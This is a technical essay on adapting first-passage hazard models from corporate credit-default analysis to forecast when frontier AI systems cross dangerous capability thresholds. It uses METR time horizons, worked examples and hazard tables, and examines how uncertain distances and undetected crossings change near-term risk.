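# First-Passage Hazard Models as a Forecast of When AI Systems Reach Dangerous Capability Levels

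## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

In probability theory, first-passage models describe when a quantity that moves partly at random first reaches a given level. Credit analysts use them to estimate when a company will default on its debts. People who plan safeguards for advanced AI, in companies or governments, face a question of the same form. They need to know how likely a developer's systems are to reach a given dangerous level of ability within three months, one year, or two years. A single best-guess date is a poor answer because it leaves out the uncertainty. If one planner expects systems to reach that level in two years, give or take two months, and another expects it in two years, give or take eighteen months, both would write down the same date, but only the first could safely leave preparations until next year.

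The dangerous level is usually called a *capability threshold*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these thresholds as reference levels at which access to a model would "significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm", compared with existing tools. That wording fits misuse by people, but the term also covers harm that a system could cause by itself. The level may come from a developer's safety policy, a law or an outside analyst.

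### The vocabulary of barriers

A river rising towards the top of an embankment in spring illustrates the terms. The *barrier* is the top of the embankment, and the *distance* is the gap between it and the water. The *drift* is the average daily rise from snowmelt. Rain and dry spells cause departures from that average, and the *volatility* is the size of these departures. A *diffusion* is a quantity that moves continuously in this way, with a drift and random fluctuations around it. The *first-passage time* is when the water first reaches the top.

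The forecast is for the first time the water rises above the embankment. Water that came over on Tuesday may have dropped back below it by Friday, so the chance of a flood by Friday is larger than the chance of finding the water above the embankment on Friday.

The *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard stayed constant at 0.1 per month, the chance of the event would be 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, within three months, 70% within a year, and 91% within two years. In a barrier model, the hazard changes over time. If a good gauge shows the water two metres below the brim, the hazard for the next hour is almost zero, and it rises as the melt continues. If the gauge is bad, the water might already be at the brim, so an observer has to allow for a flood within the next hour. Credit analysts face the same problem with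 noisy accounting reports.

Writers on AI also use "hazard" for other things. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), for example, uses it for the rate at which an AI system fails as it works through a single task, which is unrelated to the date on which a developer reaches a threshold.

### How default became a barrier problem

Robert Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) models a firm whose assets fluctuate in value and that owes a fixed sum on a single date. If the assets are worth less than the debt on that date, the shareholders default and the bondholders take the firm, because the shareholders' liability is limited. The probability of default can then be calculated from the current value of the assets, their drift and volatility, the size of the debt and the time left until it is due.

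In Merton's version, default can happen only on the day the debt falls due. Fischer Black and John Cox, in *Valuing Corporate Securities* (1976), allowed for covenants, clauses that let bondholders take over once the assets fall to a stated level. The time of default is then a first-passage time, the first moment the assets reach that level. Suppose a firm has assets of 120, a debt of 100 due in a year, a yearly volatility of 20% and, for simplicity, no drift in the logarithm of asset value. The chance that its assets are below 100 at the end of the year is about 18%. The chance that they touch 100 at some point during the year is about 36%, exactly double, because assets that have just touched 100 are as likely to finish the year above it as below.

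Even in finance, the modeler has to choose where to put the barrier. A well-known commercial version of the model, which KMV developed and Moody's now sells, sets it at all of a company's short-term debt plus half of its long-term debt. The one-half is a working rule and isn't derived from a theorem.

Carrying the model over to AI means finding a counterpart for each of its parts:

| Part of the model | Corporate default | Dangerous AI capability |
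|---|---|---|
| Moving quantity | Value of the firm's assets | Capability of the developer's best system |
| Barrier | Level of debt | Capability threshold |
| Occasional, imperfect reading | Accounting report | Evaluation (a set of tests of a model) |
| Event | Default | Crossing of the threshold |

The row on readings accounts for much of the analogy's appeal. Outsiders have to infer both the true value of a firm's assets and the true capability of a developer's systems from reports that arrive at intervals and contain errors.

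### Where the analogy is loose

A firm usually drifts away from its default barrier. Its assets grow in an average year, so default requires a run of bad luck or one large loss, and many firms never come near it. AI capability drifts towards its threshold. A diffusion with a steady drift towards its barrier is certain to reach it eventually, whereas one that drifts away may never do so. Among equally strong firms, the less volatile one is safer, but this intuition can mislead when applied to AI, because capability that advances steadily still reaches the threshold. Over a year or two, its average speed and the distance it has to cover will often matter more than its volatility.

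Default is also hard to miss, because creditors know when a payment fails to arrive. No comparable event shows that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. A model may have an ability before anyone tests for it, or testers may put too little effort into *elicitation*, which means drawing out the model's best performance. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, distinguishes two failures, biased estimates of how dangerous AI systems are and long lags before testers notice a crossing. It attributes both to uncertainty about how capability develops and to competition between the leading developers.

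METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that evaluating one model takes at least a week or two and that it may skip some releases. A forecast for AI therefore needs to include the probability of an *undetected crossing*, one that has already happened without anyone having established it. A credit analyst does not need an equivalent probability, because the analyst can assume that a firm still paying its debts has not defaulted.

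Thousands of companies have debts, and some default every year, so an analyst can check whether firms with an estimated risk of 2% default about 2% of the time. Frontier AI has too few cases to estimate a rate this way. METR's log of updates from March 2025 to May 2026 names models from seven developers, and each developer can cross a given threshold for the first time only once. Their crossings would probably bunch together because they use similar methods and learn from one another, so they would provide less evidence than seven independent cases.

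### A scale for distance

Distance needs a unit, and the most convenient one comes from METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time.

To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The curve has the form

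log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

where α reflects the ability of the system and β the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. Success and failure are equally likely where the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon H satisfies log₂ H = α/β. GPT-4, for instance, has a horizon of about four minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. They also note that 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, and that METR uses an expert's figure for those.

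The measure describes how difficult the work is, though people often misread it as the number of hours a system can run unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

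If H* is the horizon that corresponds to the threshold, the distance is log₂(H*/H), the number of doublings still to go. Going from two hours to sixteen, for example, takes three doublings. The logarithm turns a steady exponential trend into a straight line with a constant drift, which is also why credit analysts use the logarithm of asset value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a drift of roughly 1.7 doublings a year. If a measured horizon may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the distance may be wrong by one doubling in either direction.

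One fault of the scale is that doublings are not all equally hard. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimate the relationship from the data. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises close to linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. This affects a forecast less than it might seem to, because when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly and rescaled the results, the figures were almost identical to METR's. A distance computed from METR's figures thus behaves rather like a distance in ability, even where the figure in hours is less reliable. This result covers only the current tasks, which run up to about 30 hours, and they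 see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same line.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while a threshold may concern something else, such as help with a biological weapon. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. That is five to seven doublings, or three to four years at one doubling every seven months. Anyone who states a dangerous capability as a time horizon has to justify the conversion, because an error there can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

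The same author thinks there is a good argument that an AI system of fully human generality would have an infinite horizon. A threshold set there would be infinitely many doublings away, so no constant drift would ever reach it. The scale suits thresholds at a definite, finite horizon.

### What others have modelled

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published forecast that fits a default-type barrier model to measurements of dangerous capability, though the literature is new and scattered, so one could have gone unnoticed. Several existing models use part of the idea.

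The paper with the most similar title is *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025). It models a parameter, such as training compute, that varies randomly around a critical value. When the parameter exceeds that value, the system jumps out of a safe state and losses can be enormous. If losses grow without limit near the critical value, the probability of an extreme loss becomes nearly equal to the probability of a crossing. But the parameter has only a distribution and no path through time, so the result cannot give the probability of a crossing within a year. Perrier leaves random dynamics to future work and does not fit the result to data.

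*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) does include time. It treats two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence as holders of a financial option. In models of this family, a player acts when a fluctuating value first reaches a trigger, so the date of deployment is a first-passage time. However, the value is that of the prize, and the players choose the trigger themselves. Tan's main finding is about incentives. Because a catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike, the harm it would do does not affect the decision whether to wait.

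Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use a hazard that depends on capability. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capability is an index that ends at 1, the point at which a model surpasses human scientists in every domain. Danger accumulates each month a model is in use. It also accumulates with each unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the hazard a lower bound that depends on capability and shrinks exponentially as safety knowledge grows. In both papers, the event is a catastrophe, and capability growth is an input. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows 18 months for capability to reach 1 at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario rather than estimated from AI data.

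*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows from credit risk, but its formula, unlike a first-passage model, has no barrier or distance to a barrier. It replaces a bank's probability of default with the probability that an AI agent does something harmful, which is 1 − (1 − h)^T for an agent that takes T steps with a chance h of harm at each.

There are also dated forecasts of threshold crossings, based on judgement. *AI and Biological Risk* gives one author's median dates for several biological thresholds. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached…* (2025) had two forecasters. Their dates for two levels of risk from AI that does AI research were August 2027 and February 2028, but the event being forecast is the company's announcement, which may come well after the crossing. A planner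 also cannot work out from a median date alone how much of the probability falls within the next three months.

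## Crossing times when the distance is known

A barrier model gives the probability of a crossing by any given date from only three numbers: the present distance d, the drift μ and the volatility σ. Suppose for now that an observer knows all three exactly.

Suppose a developer's best system had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and an analyst puts the capability threshold at 96 hours, a figure invented for this example. Going from 12 hours to 96 takes three doublings, so d = 3. The drift is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is meant to reflect recent progress rather than the slower average since 2019. The volatility is 0.5, so the advance over one year has a standard deviation of half a doubling.

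Dividing 3 by 2.8 gives an expected crossing after just under 13 months. The rest of the model describes how the probability spreads around that date.

### From the end point to the first crossing

After t years, the advance in doublings follows a normal distribution with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the chance that capability is above the threshold at time t is Φ((μt − d)/(σ√t)). In the example, this chance is 34.5% after one year. This figure excludes paths that reached the threshold during the year but ended the year below it.

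Without drift, a symmetry argument accounts for the paths that touch the barrier and finish below it. Reflecting the part of such a path after its first touch across the barrier gives an equally likely path that finishes above. The probability of touching the barrier is therefore twice the probability of finishing beyond it, as it was for the firm with assets of 120 and a debt of 100.

Drift breaks the symmetry, because it makes the path that finishes above more likely than its mirror image. A correction factor repairs the argument. Imagine a second, fictitious set of paths that start as far beyond the barrier as the real ones start short of it. At the barrier, the density of the real paths is always exp(2μd/σ²) times that of the fictitious ones. This ratio does not depend on t, so if the fictitious density is scaled up by it and subtracted from the real one, the two cancel at the barrier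 at every moment. What remains on the near side is the density of paths that have never crossed, a formula that Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, use to study how risk changes over time. Its total is the probability of no crossing. Subtracting that from one gives the probability that the first-passage time T is at most t:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((μt − d)/(σ√t)) + exp(2μd/σ²) · Φ((−μt − d)/(σ√t)).

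The part after the plus sign is the probability of having crossed and dropped back. In the example, it adds 3.2 percentage points, bringing the total probability of crossing within a year to about 38%. The two parts were equal for the firm without drift, but here the drift is strong compared with the volatility, so few paths drop back.

Dropping back is an odd idea for AI, since a developer that builds a weaker model still has the stronger one. Some models allow only upward movement. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006), a review of first-passage models in medicine and engineering, describes one based on the gamma process, whose paths never fall. The probability of no crossing by time t is then the probability that the total advance is less than d. The two approaches need not differ much over a year, because the correction for dropping back is so small, but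 they can differ over a few weeks, because a gamma process moves in jumps.

### The spread of crossing dates

Differentiating the crossing probability with respect to t gives the density of crossing dates,

f(t) = d / (σ√(2πt³)) · exp(−(d − μt)² / (2σ²t)).

This is the inverse Gaussian distribution, with mean d/μ and variance dσ²/μ³. It describes the time any steadily drifting diffusion takes to first reach a fixed level. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (Salariseddigh and Deppe, 2026) applies it to the arrival times of molecules that a fluid carries to a receiver. In the AI example, the mean is 12.9 months, which falls in March 2027, and the standard deviation is 2.2 months.

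The variance of the crossing time is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift, so slower progress delays the crossing and makes its date much less certain. At one doubling every seven months, the average since 2019, the mean crossing time would be 21 months, with a standard deviation of 4.6 months. The chance of a crossing within a year would fall from 38% to less than 1%.

Volatility has a weaker and less obvious effect. Doubling it to 1.0 raises the chance of a crossing within a year from 38% to 49%, but lowers the chance within eighteen months from 98% to 88%. This is because higher volatility makes both early and late crossings more likely.

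The choice of unit does not affect the forecast. Aalen and Gjessing point out that the crossing time depends on the three inputs only through the ratios d/σ and μ/σ, which are 6 and 5.6 in the example. An analyst who counted in factors of ten instead of doublings would rescale all three inputs by the same factor and get the same dates. The analyst can also model either the horizon in hours, which grows exponentially with random fluctuations, or its logarithm, which follows a linear trend with random fluctuations, because both reach the threshold at the same moment.

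### How the hazard rises

The hazard rate at time t is f(t) divided by the probability of no crossing before t. The example gives the following values.

| Months after February 2026 | Probability of having crossed | Hazard per month | Chance of crossing in the next three months, if not yet crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0004% |
| 6 | 0.0004% | 0.00002 | 2.3% |
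| 9 | 2.3% | 0.04 | 36% |
| 12 | 38% | 0.30 | 74% |
| 15 | 84% | 0.59 | 88% |
| 18 | 98% | 0.79 | 93% |

The hazard stays near zero for the first six months, then rises about eightfold between the ninth month and the twelfth. A planner who reviewed the risk every quarter and looked only three months ahead would see a risk of 0%, 0%, 2% and then 36%.

The hazard rises at first but eventually approaches a limit of μ²/(2σ²), which is 15.7 a year in the example, or 1.3 a month. Drift carries the paths that have not yet crossed towards the barrier, random movement spreads them out, and those that reach the barrier drop out. Aalen and Gjessing show that the remaining paths' distances from the barrier settle into a fixed distribution with density (μ²/σ⁴) · x · exp(−μx/σ²), where x is the distance. In the example, the mean distance is only 0.18 doublings. Once the distribution has settled, the same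 fraction of the remaining paths crosses in each unit of time, so the hazard stays constant. The limit is proportional to μ², so doubling the drift quadruples it.

That settled distribution also explains why some hazards mainly rise and others mainly fall. The hazard mainly rises if the process starts much farther away than most of the distribution, as in the AI example, where it starts 3 doublings away, compared with 0.18 for the distribution. If the process starts very close, the hazard peaks almost at once and then falls. *Passage times of perturbed subordinators with application to reliability* (2012) cites a result of Chhikara and Folks that the hazard of an inverse Gaussian distribution always rises first and then falls. In the AI example, the peak comes after more than twenty years and is barely above the limit, so it doesn't matter in practice.

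Medical data show the same delay. Aalen and Gjessing fitted a version of the model to 193 patients with throat cancer, using general condition and tumour spread at diagnosis as measures of distance. Patients with less advanced disease had almost no risk of death for a while, and after about a year their risk gradually caught up with that of the sicker group. A model in which one group's hazard is always a fixed multiple of the other's could not have reproduced this pattern.

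Distance and drift also affect hazard differently for AI developers. If a developer has the same drift as a rival but is one doubling behind, it follows the same hazard curve about four months later, and its hazard eventually becomes just as high. A developer with a lower drift keeps a lower hazard even in the long run. A capability evaluation is evidence about the distance d, while a larger research budget or a new source of computing power should mainly change the drift μ.

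### Why the near future looks safe

Over a short time h, the drift moves capability by μh and random fluctuations move it by roughly σ√h. In one week of the example, these come to about 0.05 and 0.07 doublings. Covering three doublings in that week would take a fluctuation of more than forty standard deviations.

The formula shows how fast the probability disappears. When h is small, the chance of a crossing is close to a constant times

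√h · exp(−d²/(2σ²h)).

As h shrinks, the exponent tends to minus infinity, and the exponential falls faster than any power of h. The probability divided by h therefore goes to zero, so the hazard at the start is exactly zero. If the hazard were constant and positive, halving a short period would roughly halve the risk. In the example, the chance of a crossing within three months is about 3 in 10²⁰, and halving the period to six weeks divides that chance by more than 10³⁰.

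Credit analysts regard this as a defect. Katz and Shokhirev (2010), in *Default Risk Modeling Beyond the First-Passage Approximation*, note that the model gives a bond close to maturity almost no risk of default, so investors should ask for no extra yield on it, but in practice they always do. They tried softening the barrier, so that a firm whose assets fall to the level of its debts may still recover. The short-term risk then shrank less abruptly for firms already at the barrier, but it still vanished for a firm at a known distance from it. They expect it to vanish in any continuous diffusion with a known starting point.

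Uncertainty about the speed of progress does not remove the problem either. Aalen and Gjessing also solve the case where the drift is drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose the analyst in the example thinks the drift is 2.8 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance of a crossing within a year rises from 38% to 43%, and the chance within eighteen months falls from 98% to 85%. The chance within three months is still less than one in a trillion, because even unexpectedly fast progress needs time to add up to three doublings.

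Uncertainty about the drift matters more when the crossing is late. The chance of no crossing within two years is about 1 in 12,000 with a fixed drift of 2.8, but about 4% with the uncertain drift, which allows for slow progress. An observer who knew that the threshold was still uncrossed after two years would have good reason to conclude that the drift was lower than 2.8. The fixed-drift model rules out that explanation, so the delay could only be due to chance, and the model would still predict a crossing within weeks.

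The assurance about the next three months thus depends on assuming that the observer knows the distance and that capability moves without jumps. Neither assumption is a finding about AI. If the real distance might be half a doubling instead of three, or if one new model can advance capability by several doublings at once, the assurance no longer holds.

### Drifting away and drifting towards

Suppose the firm with assets of 120, a debt of 100 and a yearly volatility of 20% now has assets whose logarithm grows by 0.05 a year on average. When the drift is away from the barrier, Lee and Whitmore give the probability of ever reaching it as exp(−2μd/σ²), where μ is now the speed of moving away. For this firm, the distance d is the logarithm of 1.2, or 0.18, so the probability is 63%. With assets of 200, it would be 18%. The risk is greatest early on, because if the firm survives the first years,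 its assets have probably grown well above its debt.

If a process drifts towards the barrier, it will eventually cross it, whatever the distance and volatility. Lee and Whitmore mention a study by Lancaster that treats a strike this way. The distance is the gap between the positions of management and workers, which tends to shrink, and the strike ends when the gap reaches zero. AI capability in the example resembles the strike more than the firm.

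A process with no drift lies between these cases. It also reaches the barrier eventually, but the expected waiting time is infinite, so knowing that a crossing is certain can be of little use for planning. For AI, that certainty also depends on the model's assumptions that the threshold stays at a finite distance and the drift stays positive. A lasting halt to development, or a limit to what current methods can achieve, would break the second assumption. Within eighteen months, the forecast depends far more on the size of the drift than on what happens in the long run.

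### Hazard models without a distance

Credit analysts also use models that have no barrier. In these *reduced-form* models, as Katz and Shokhirev describe them, the analyst estimates a hazard rate h(t) directly from the market prices of a firm's debt and obtains the probability of survival Ω from dΩ/dt = −h(t)Ω. The hazard is positive from the first day, so short-term bonds carry some risk, but the model does not explain why a firm defaults.

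The difference is large even when two models have the same mean crossing time. A constant hazard of 0.93 a year, which matches the mean in the AI example, gives a 21% chance of a crossing within three months, 61% within a year and 75% within eighteen months. The barrier model gives practically zero, 38% and 98% for the same periods.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a hazard model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should expect about AGI if they have been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and have heard only how much effort and computing power went into it each year and that AGI did not yet exist.

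In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A classical answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Applied to AI, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

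1/(N + n/v),

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how much the failures count. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the model by a research group that studies AI trends, gives an example. If the starting chance is 1/100, then 100 failures lower it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10.

Davidson chose N = 300 and v = 1, mainly by judging how long other ambitious technologies had taken. After 64 years of failure, these values gave a 1/364 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 4% chance by the end of 2036. The 2036 figure rose to 8% when trials were counted by growth in research effort, and to 15% when they were counted by growth in computing power. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

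With yearly trials, Davidson's hazard falls a little each year that AGI fails to arrive, because a year of failure is evidence that the task is hard if the observer doesn't know how far the work has come. In the barrier example, the observer knows the distance and the speed, so the hazard instead rises as the months pass without a crossing and the threshold gets closer.

According to Davidson, the main weakness of leaving out the distance to the goal is that the model's near-term probabilities were too high in 2021, when the best systems were far from AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered the estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. The model also has trouble representing a belief that the goal lies within a certain range. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ computing operations, and 90% confident that 10⁴⁰ would be enough. If each tenfold increase counts as a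 trial, the model puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, near the bottom of the range.

Davidson himself says a different method is better when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come and how fast they are moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizon, introduced four years later, provides such a measure for a threshold at a definite horizon, and there a barrier model uses evidence that a bare hazard rate leaves out. Davidson's approach is easier to defend where no credible distance exists. That may be true of AGI, if full human generality corresponds to an infinite horizon, and of a biological threshold that an analyst can convert into hours only by guessing. In such cases a precise-looking d would produce false confidence about the coming months, while a hazard model would still assign some probability to a crossing in that period.

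Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, much like the hazard in a barrier model. But after a few decades, the results were within a factor of two of those from the simple model, because Davidson made no assumption about how many steps remained in 2020 and there could have been only one.

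## How uncertainty about the distance changes the hazard

The near-zero risk in the first months of the running example depended on knowing the distance exactly. Credit analysts have worked out how the hazard changes when the distance is uncertain, as it is for firms with unreliable accounts. Most of their results also apply to AI, except those that assume every default is noticed.

### What bondholders can infer from noisy accounts

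*Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* (Duffie and Lando, 2001) models a firm whose owners always know what its assets are worth and close it when their value falls to a certain threshold. Bondholders know the threshold but can't see the assets. They get periodic accounting reports, each with a random error, and can always see whether the firm is still open.

In the numerical example, the owners close the firm when its assets fall to 78, and the assets have a volatility of 5% a year. A year ago, an exact report valued them at 86.3. A new report gives the same figure, but its error has a standard deviation of 10%.

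The bondholders first combine the two reports. After a year of fluctuations, the old figure is still accurate to within about 5%, which is half the error of the new one. They weight each figure by the inverse square of its error, so the old figure gets four times the weight of the new one. Their combined estimate of the assets' present value is a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 4.5%.

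They then use the fact that the firm is still open. If its assets were now only 1% above the barrier, they would quite probably have touched it at some point during the year. Let z be the distance a year ago and x the distance now, both measured in logarithms. The chance that the assets went from one to the other in time t without touching the barrier is

1 − exp(−2zx/(σ²t)).

The chance of having survived so far is 55% for a firm now 1% above the barrier and 98% for a firm 5% above it. Multiplying the bell curve by this chance and rescaling the result to add up to one gives the distribution of assets given survival, which falls to zero at the barrier.

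The last step is to average the first-passage probability over the distribution of possible distances. This gives a 6.7% probability of default within a year, compared with 2.9% if the new report were exact. The difference is proportionally far greater over shorter periods. With the same inputs, the probability of default within three months is about 1.5% for the noisy report and less than 0.004% for the exact one.

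When a new report is noisy, older reports still help estimate the firm's assets, though they would be irrelevant if the new one were exact. Anything else correlated with the assets, such as the state of the economy, also helps. A forecaster with noisy capability tests has the same reason to keep using earlier results and indirect evidence.

### Where the hazard comes from

Let f(x) now be the density of the distance x, instead of the density of crossing dates, given everything the observer knows. Duffie and Lando prove that the hazard, which they call the default intensity, is

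½σ²f′(0),

where f′(0) is the slope of the density at the barrier. They explain it with a random walk. Time advances in short steps of length h, and at each step the distance grows or shrinks by σ√h with equal probability. Only a firm exactly one step from the barrier can default at the next step.

The probability that a firm is one step from the barrier is roughly the density there times the step length, or f(σ√h) · σ√h. The density is zero at the barrier and rises with slope f′(0), so one step away it is about f′(0) · σ√h, and the probability of being there is about f′(0)σ²h. Half of the firms there move to the barrier, so the chance of default during a time step of length h is about ½σ²f′(0)h. Dividing by h gives a hazard of ½σ²f′(0).

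If the observer knows that the distance is three doublings, the density is flat at zero near the barrier, so the formula gives a hazard of zero, as in the previous model. For the firm with the noisy report, the formula gives a hazard of about 4.4% a year from the first day.

The drift does not appear in the formula because it makes a step in one direction only slightly more likely than a step in the other, and this difference disappears as h shrinks. Over weeks and months, the drift still affects the hazard indirectly by changing the shape of f.

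### Doubt about the starting point or the barrier

Katz and Shokhirev, whose softened barrier lets some firms recover, also tried a starting distance that is normally distributed, with mean x₀ and standard deviation δ. They find that the hazard at the start is approximately

√(2/π) · (k/δ) · exp(−x₀²/(2δ²)),

where k measures how readily a firm at the barrier defaults. The exponential depends only on the ratio of the mean distance to its uncertainty. If the standard deviation rises from a third of the mean distance to half of it, the initial hazard becomes about eight times as high. The volatility of the assets does not appear at all, since the risk at the very start comes from firms that may already be at the barrier.

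CreditGrades, a credit model from three banks and the risk-analysis company RiskMetrics, instead treats the barrier as uncertain. Finger, Finkelstein and colleagues (2002) argue in *CreditGrades Technical Document* that nobody can know a firm's exact level of debt relative to its assets until it defaults. They used records of about 300 American firms that had defaulted to set the barrier at an average of 50% of a firm's debt, with a standard deviation of 30%. For a strong firm, almost all of the short-term default risk in the model comes from this uncertainty about the barrier.

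The CreditGrades Technical Document gets a simple formula by replacing the uncertain barrier with an uncertain asset value. It starts the random fluctuations at a date in the past, so that the asset value is already uncertain today. Some of the possible paths then reach the barrier before today, so the model gives a positive probability of default at time zero. For a firm with assets at twice the average barrier and a volatility of 25%, this probability is 1.3%.

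Finger and colleagues call this a technical artifact and accept it because the formula gives reasonable results for debts that run for six months to two years. Katz and Shokhirev call it an error because the model should condition on the firm having survived the imaginary past, and they show which term CreditGrades left out.

Replacing an uncertain barrier with an uncertain starting point is otherwise reasonable, because only the distance between them matters. An AI forecaster can likewise combine the error in measured capability with the error in the threshold's location. If these errors are independent and have standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.2 doublings, the distance has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings.

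Duffie and Lando point out that their formula fails if observers see the assets exactly and only the barrier is unknown. Default can then happen only when the assets fall to a new low, so the risk is concentrated in those moments and is zero most of the time. Similarly, if testers could measure capability exactly, a new AI system no more capable than its predecessors could not be the first to cross a threshold, wherever the threshold was.

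### What the observer knows about past crossings

The risk in the first days also depends on whether the observer would have noticed an earlier crossing.

Bondholders who watch continuously learn of a default at once. As long as none has happened, the density f of the distance to the barrier is zero at the barrier, the hazard is ½σ²f′(0), and the risk over a short period is proportional to the period's length.

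**A clear result at the last test.** Suppose nobody was watching before today, but a reliable test has just shown that the threshold is still uncrossed. This rules out distances below zero. It does not thin out the belief just short of the threshold, as a year of continuous watching would have done, so f(0) is positive. A crossing within time t then requires the distance to be smaller than the largest advance during that time. Over a very short time, this largest advance averages σ√(2t/π), so the probability of a crossing is about

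f(0) · σ√(2t/π).

The risk over four days is therefore only twice the risk over one day. This pattern holds only while random fluctuations are larger than the drift, which in the running example is true over periods shorter than about 12 days.

Even an exact measurement of the distance may leave doubt about whether the barrier was crossed earlier. In *Partial Information, Default Hazard Process, and Default-Risky Bonds*, Jeanblanc and Valchev (2004) consider bondholders who learn the exact value of a firm's assets on certain dates but are not told of a default between them. Suppose a firm has assets of 100, a barrier at 80 and a volatility of 30%. If its assets are again 100 half a year later, there is still an 11% chance that they touched 80 in the meantime. Jeanblanc and Valchev find that these bondholders should ask for a higher yield than those whose reports reveal the whole path of the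 firm's assets since the previous date. If defaults are always announced, the two kinds of report are equally useful.

If nobody would notice a crossing, the observer has no reason to rule out that the system has already passed the threshold. The probability the observer assigns to capability levels beyond the threshold is the probability that a crossing has already happened undetected. A model of this case should therefore give a positive probability of crossing at time zero, although the same feature is a mistake in CreditGrades because firms default openly.

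### Speed times density

For AI, the drift soon matters more than the fluctuations, and this leads to a simple rule for the hazard. Katz and Shokhirev start from a standard equation for the flow of probability past a point, which has one part due to drift and another due to diffusion. When the movement is towards the barrier at speed μ, the flow into it is

μf(0) + ½σ²f′(0).

If observers notice every crossing, f(0) is zero and only Duffie and Lando's formula remains. It may then look as though the speed of progress had no effect, but the speed determines the slope f′(0). Fluctuations carry systems that are very close to the threshold across it, which leaves a thin layer with little probability. Outside this layer, the density has some ordinary value f₀. Within it, the density is approximately

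f₀ · (1 − exp(−2μx/σ²)),

which has a slope of 2μf₀/σ² at the barrier. Putting this slope into Duffie and Lando's formula gives ½σ² · 2μf₀/σ², or μf₀. The volatility cancels out, and the hazard is simply the speed of progress times the density of belief near the threshold.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is within 0.1 doublings of the threshold. At 2.8 doublings a year, the system would cover that distance in 13 days, so the risk of crossing the threshold in that time is about 1%.

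The rule works when the observer's belief about the distance varies little across the thin layer, which is about σ²/(2μ) wide. In the running example this is 0.045 doublings, much less than any realistic error in measuring capability. For later dates, the hazard at time t is approximately μf(μt) divided by the probability that no crossing has happened yet, where f is the observer's starting distribution for the distance. It is evaluated at μt because progress covers that distance, on average, by time t.

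### The example with an uncertain distance

Suppose the analyst still expects the threshold to be three doublings away in February 2026, but with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the threshold is between 3 and 23 times the present time horizon. The drift is still 2.8 doublings a year and the volatility 0.5. The analyst knows that no crossing has happened so far, so the starting distribution of the distance is a normal distribution cut off at zero.

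The starting distribution has a density of 0.037 per doubling next to the threshold. Multiplying this by the speed gives an initial hazard of 0.10 a year, or about 0.9% a month, compared with zero when the distance was known. Averaging the first-passage formula over the starting distribution gives the following probabilities.

| Months after February 2026 | Probability of having crossed, distance known | Probability of having crossed, distance uncertain | Chance of crossing in the next three months, if not yet crossed, distance uncertain |
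|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 5% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.0004% | 14% | 16% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 28% | 24% |
| 12 | 38% | 45% | 32% |
| 15 | 84% | 62% | 40% |
| 18 | 98% | 77% | 47% |

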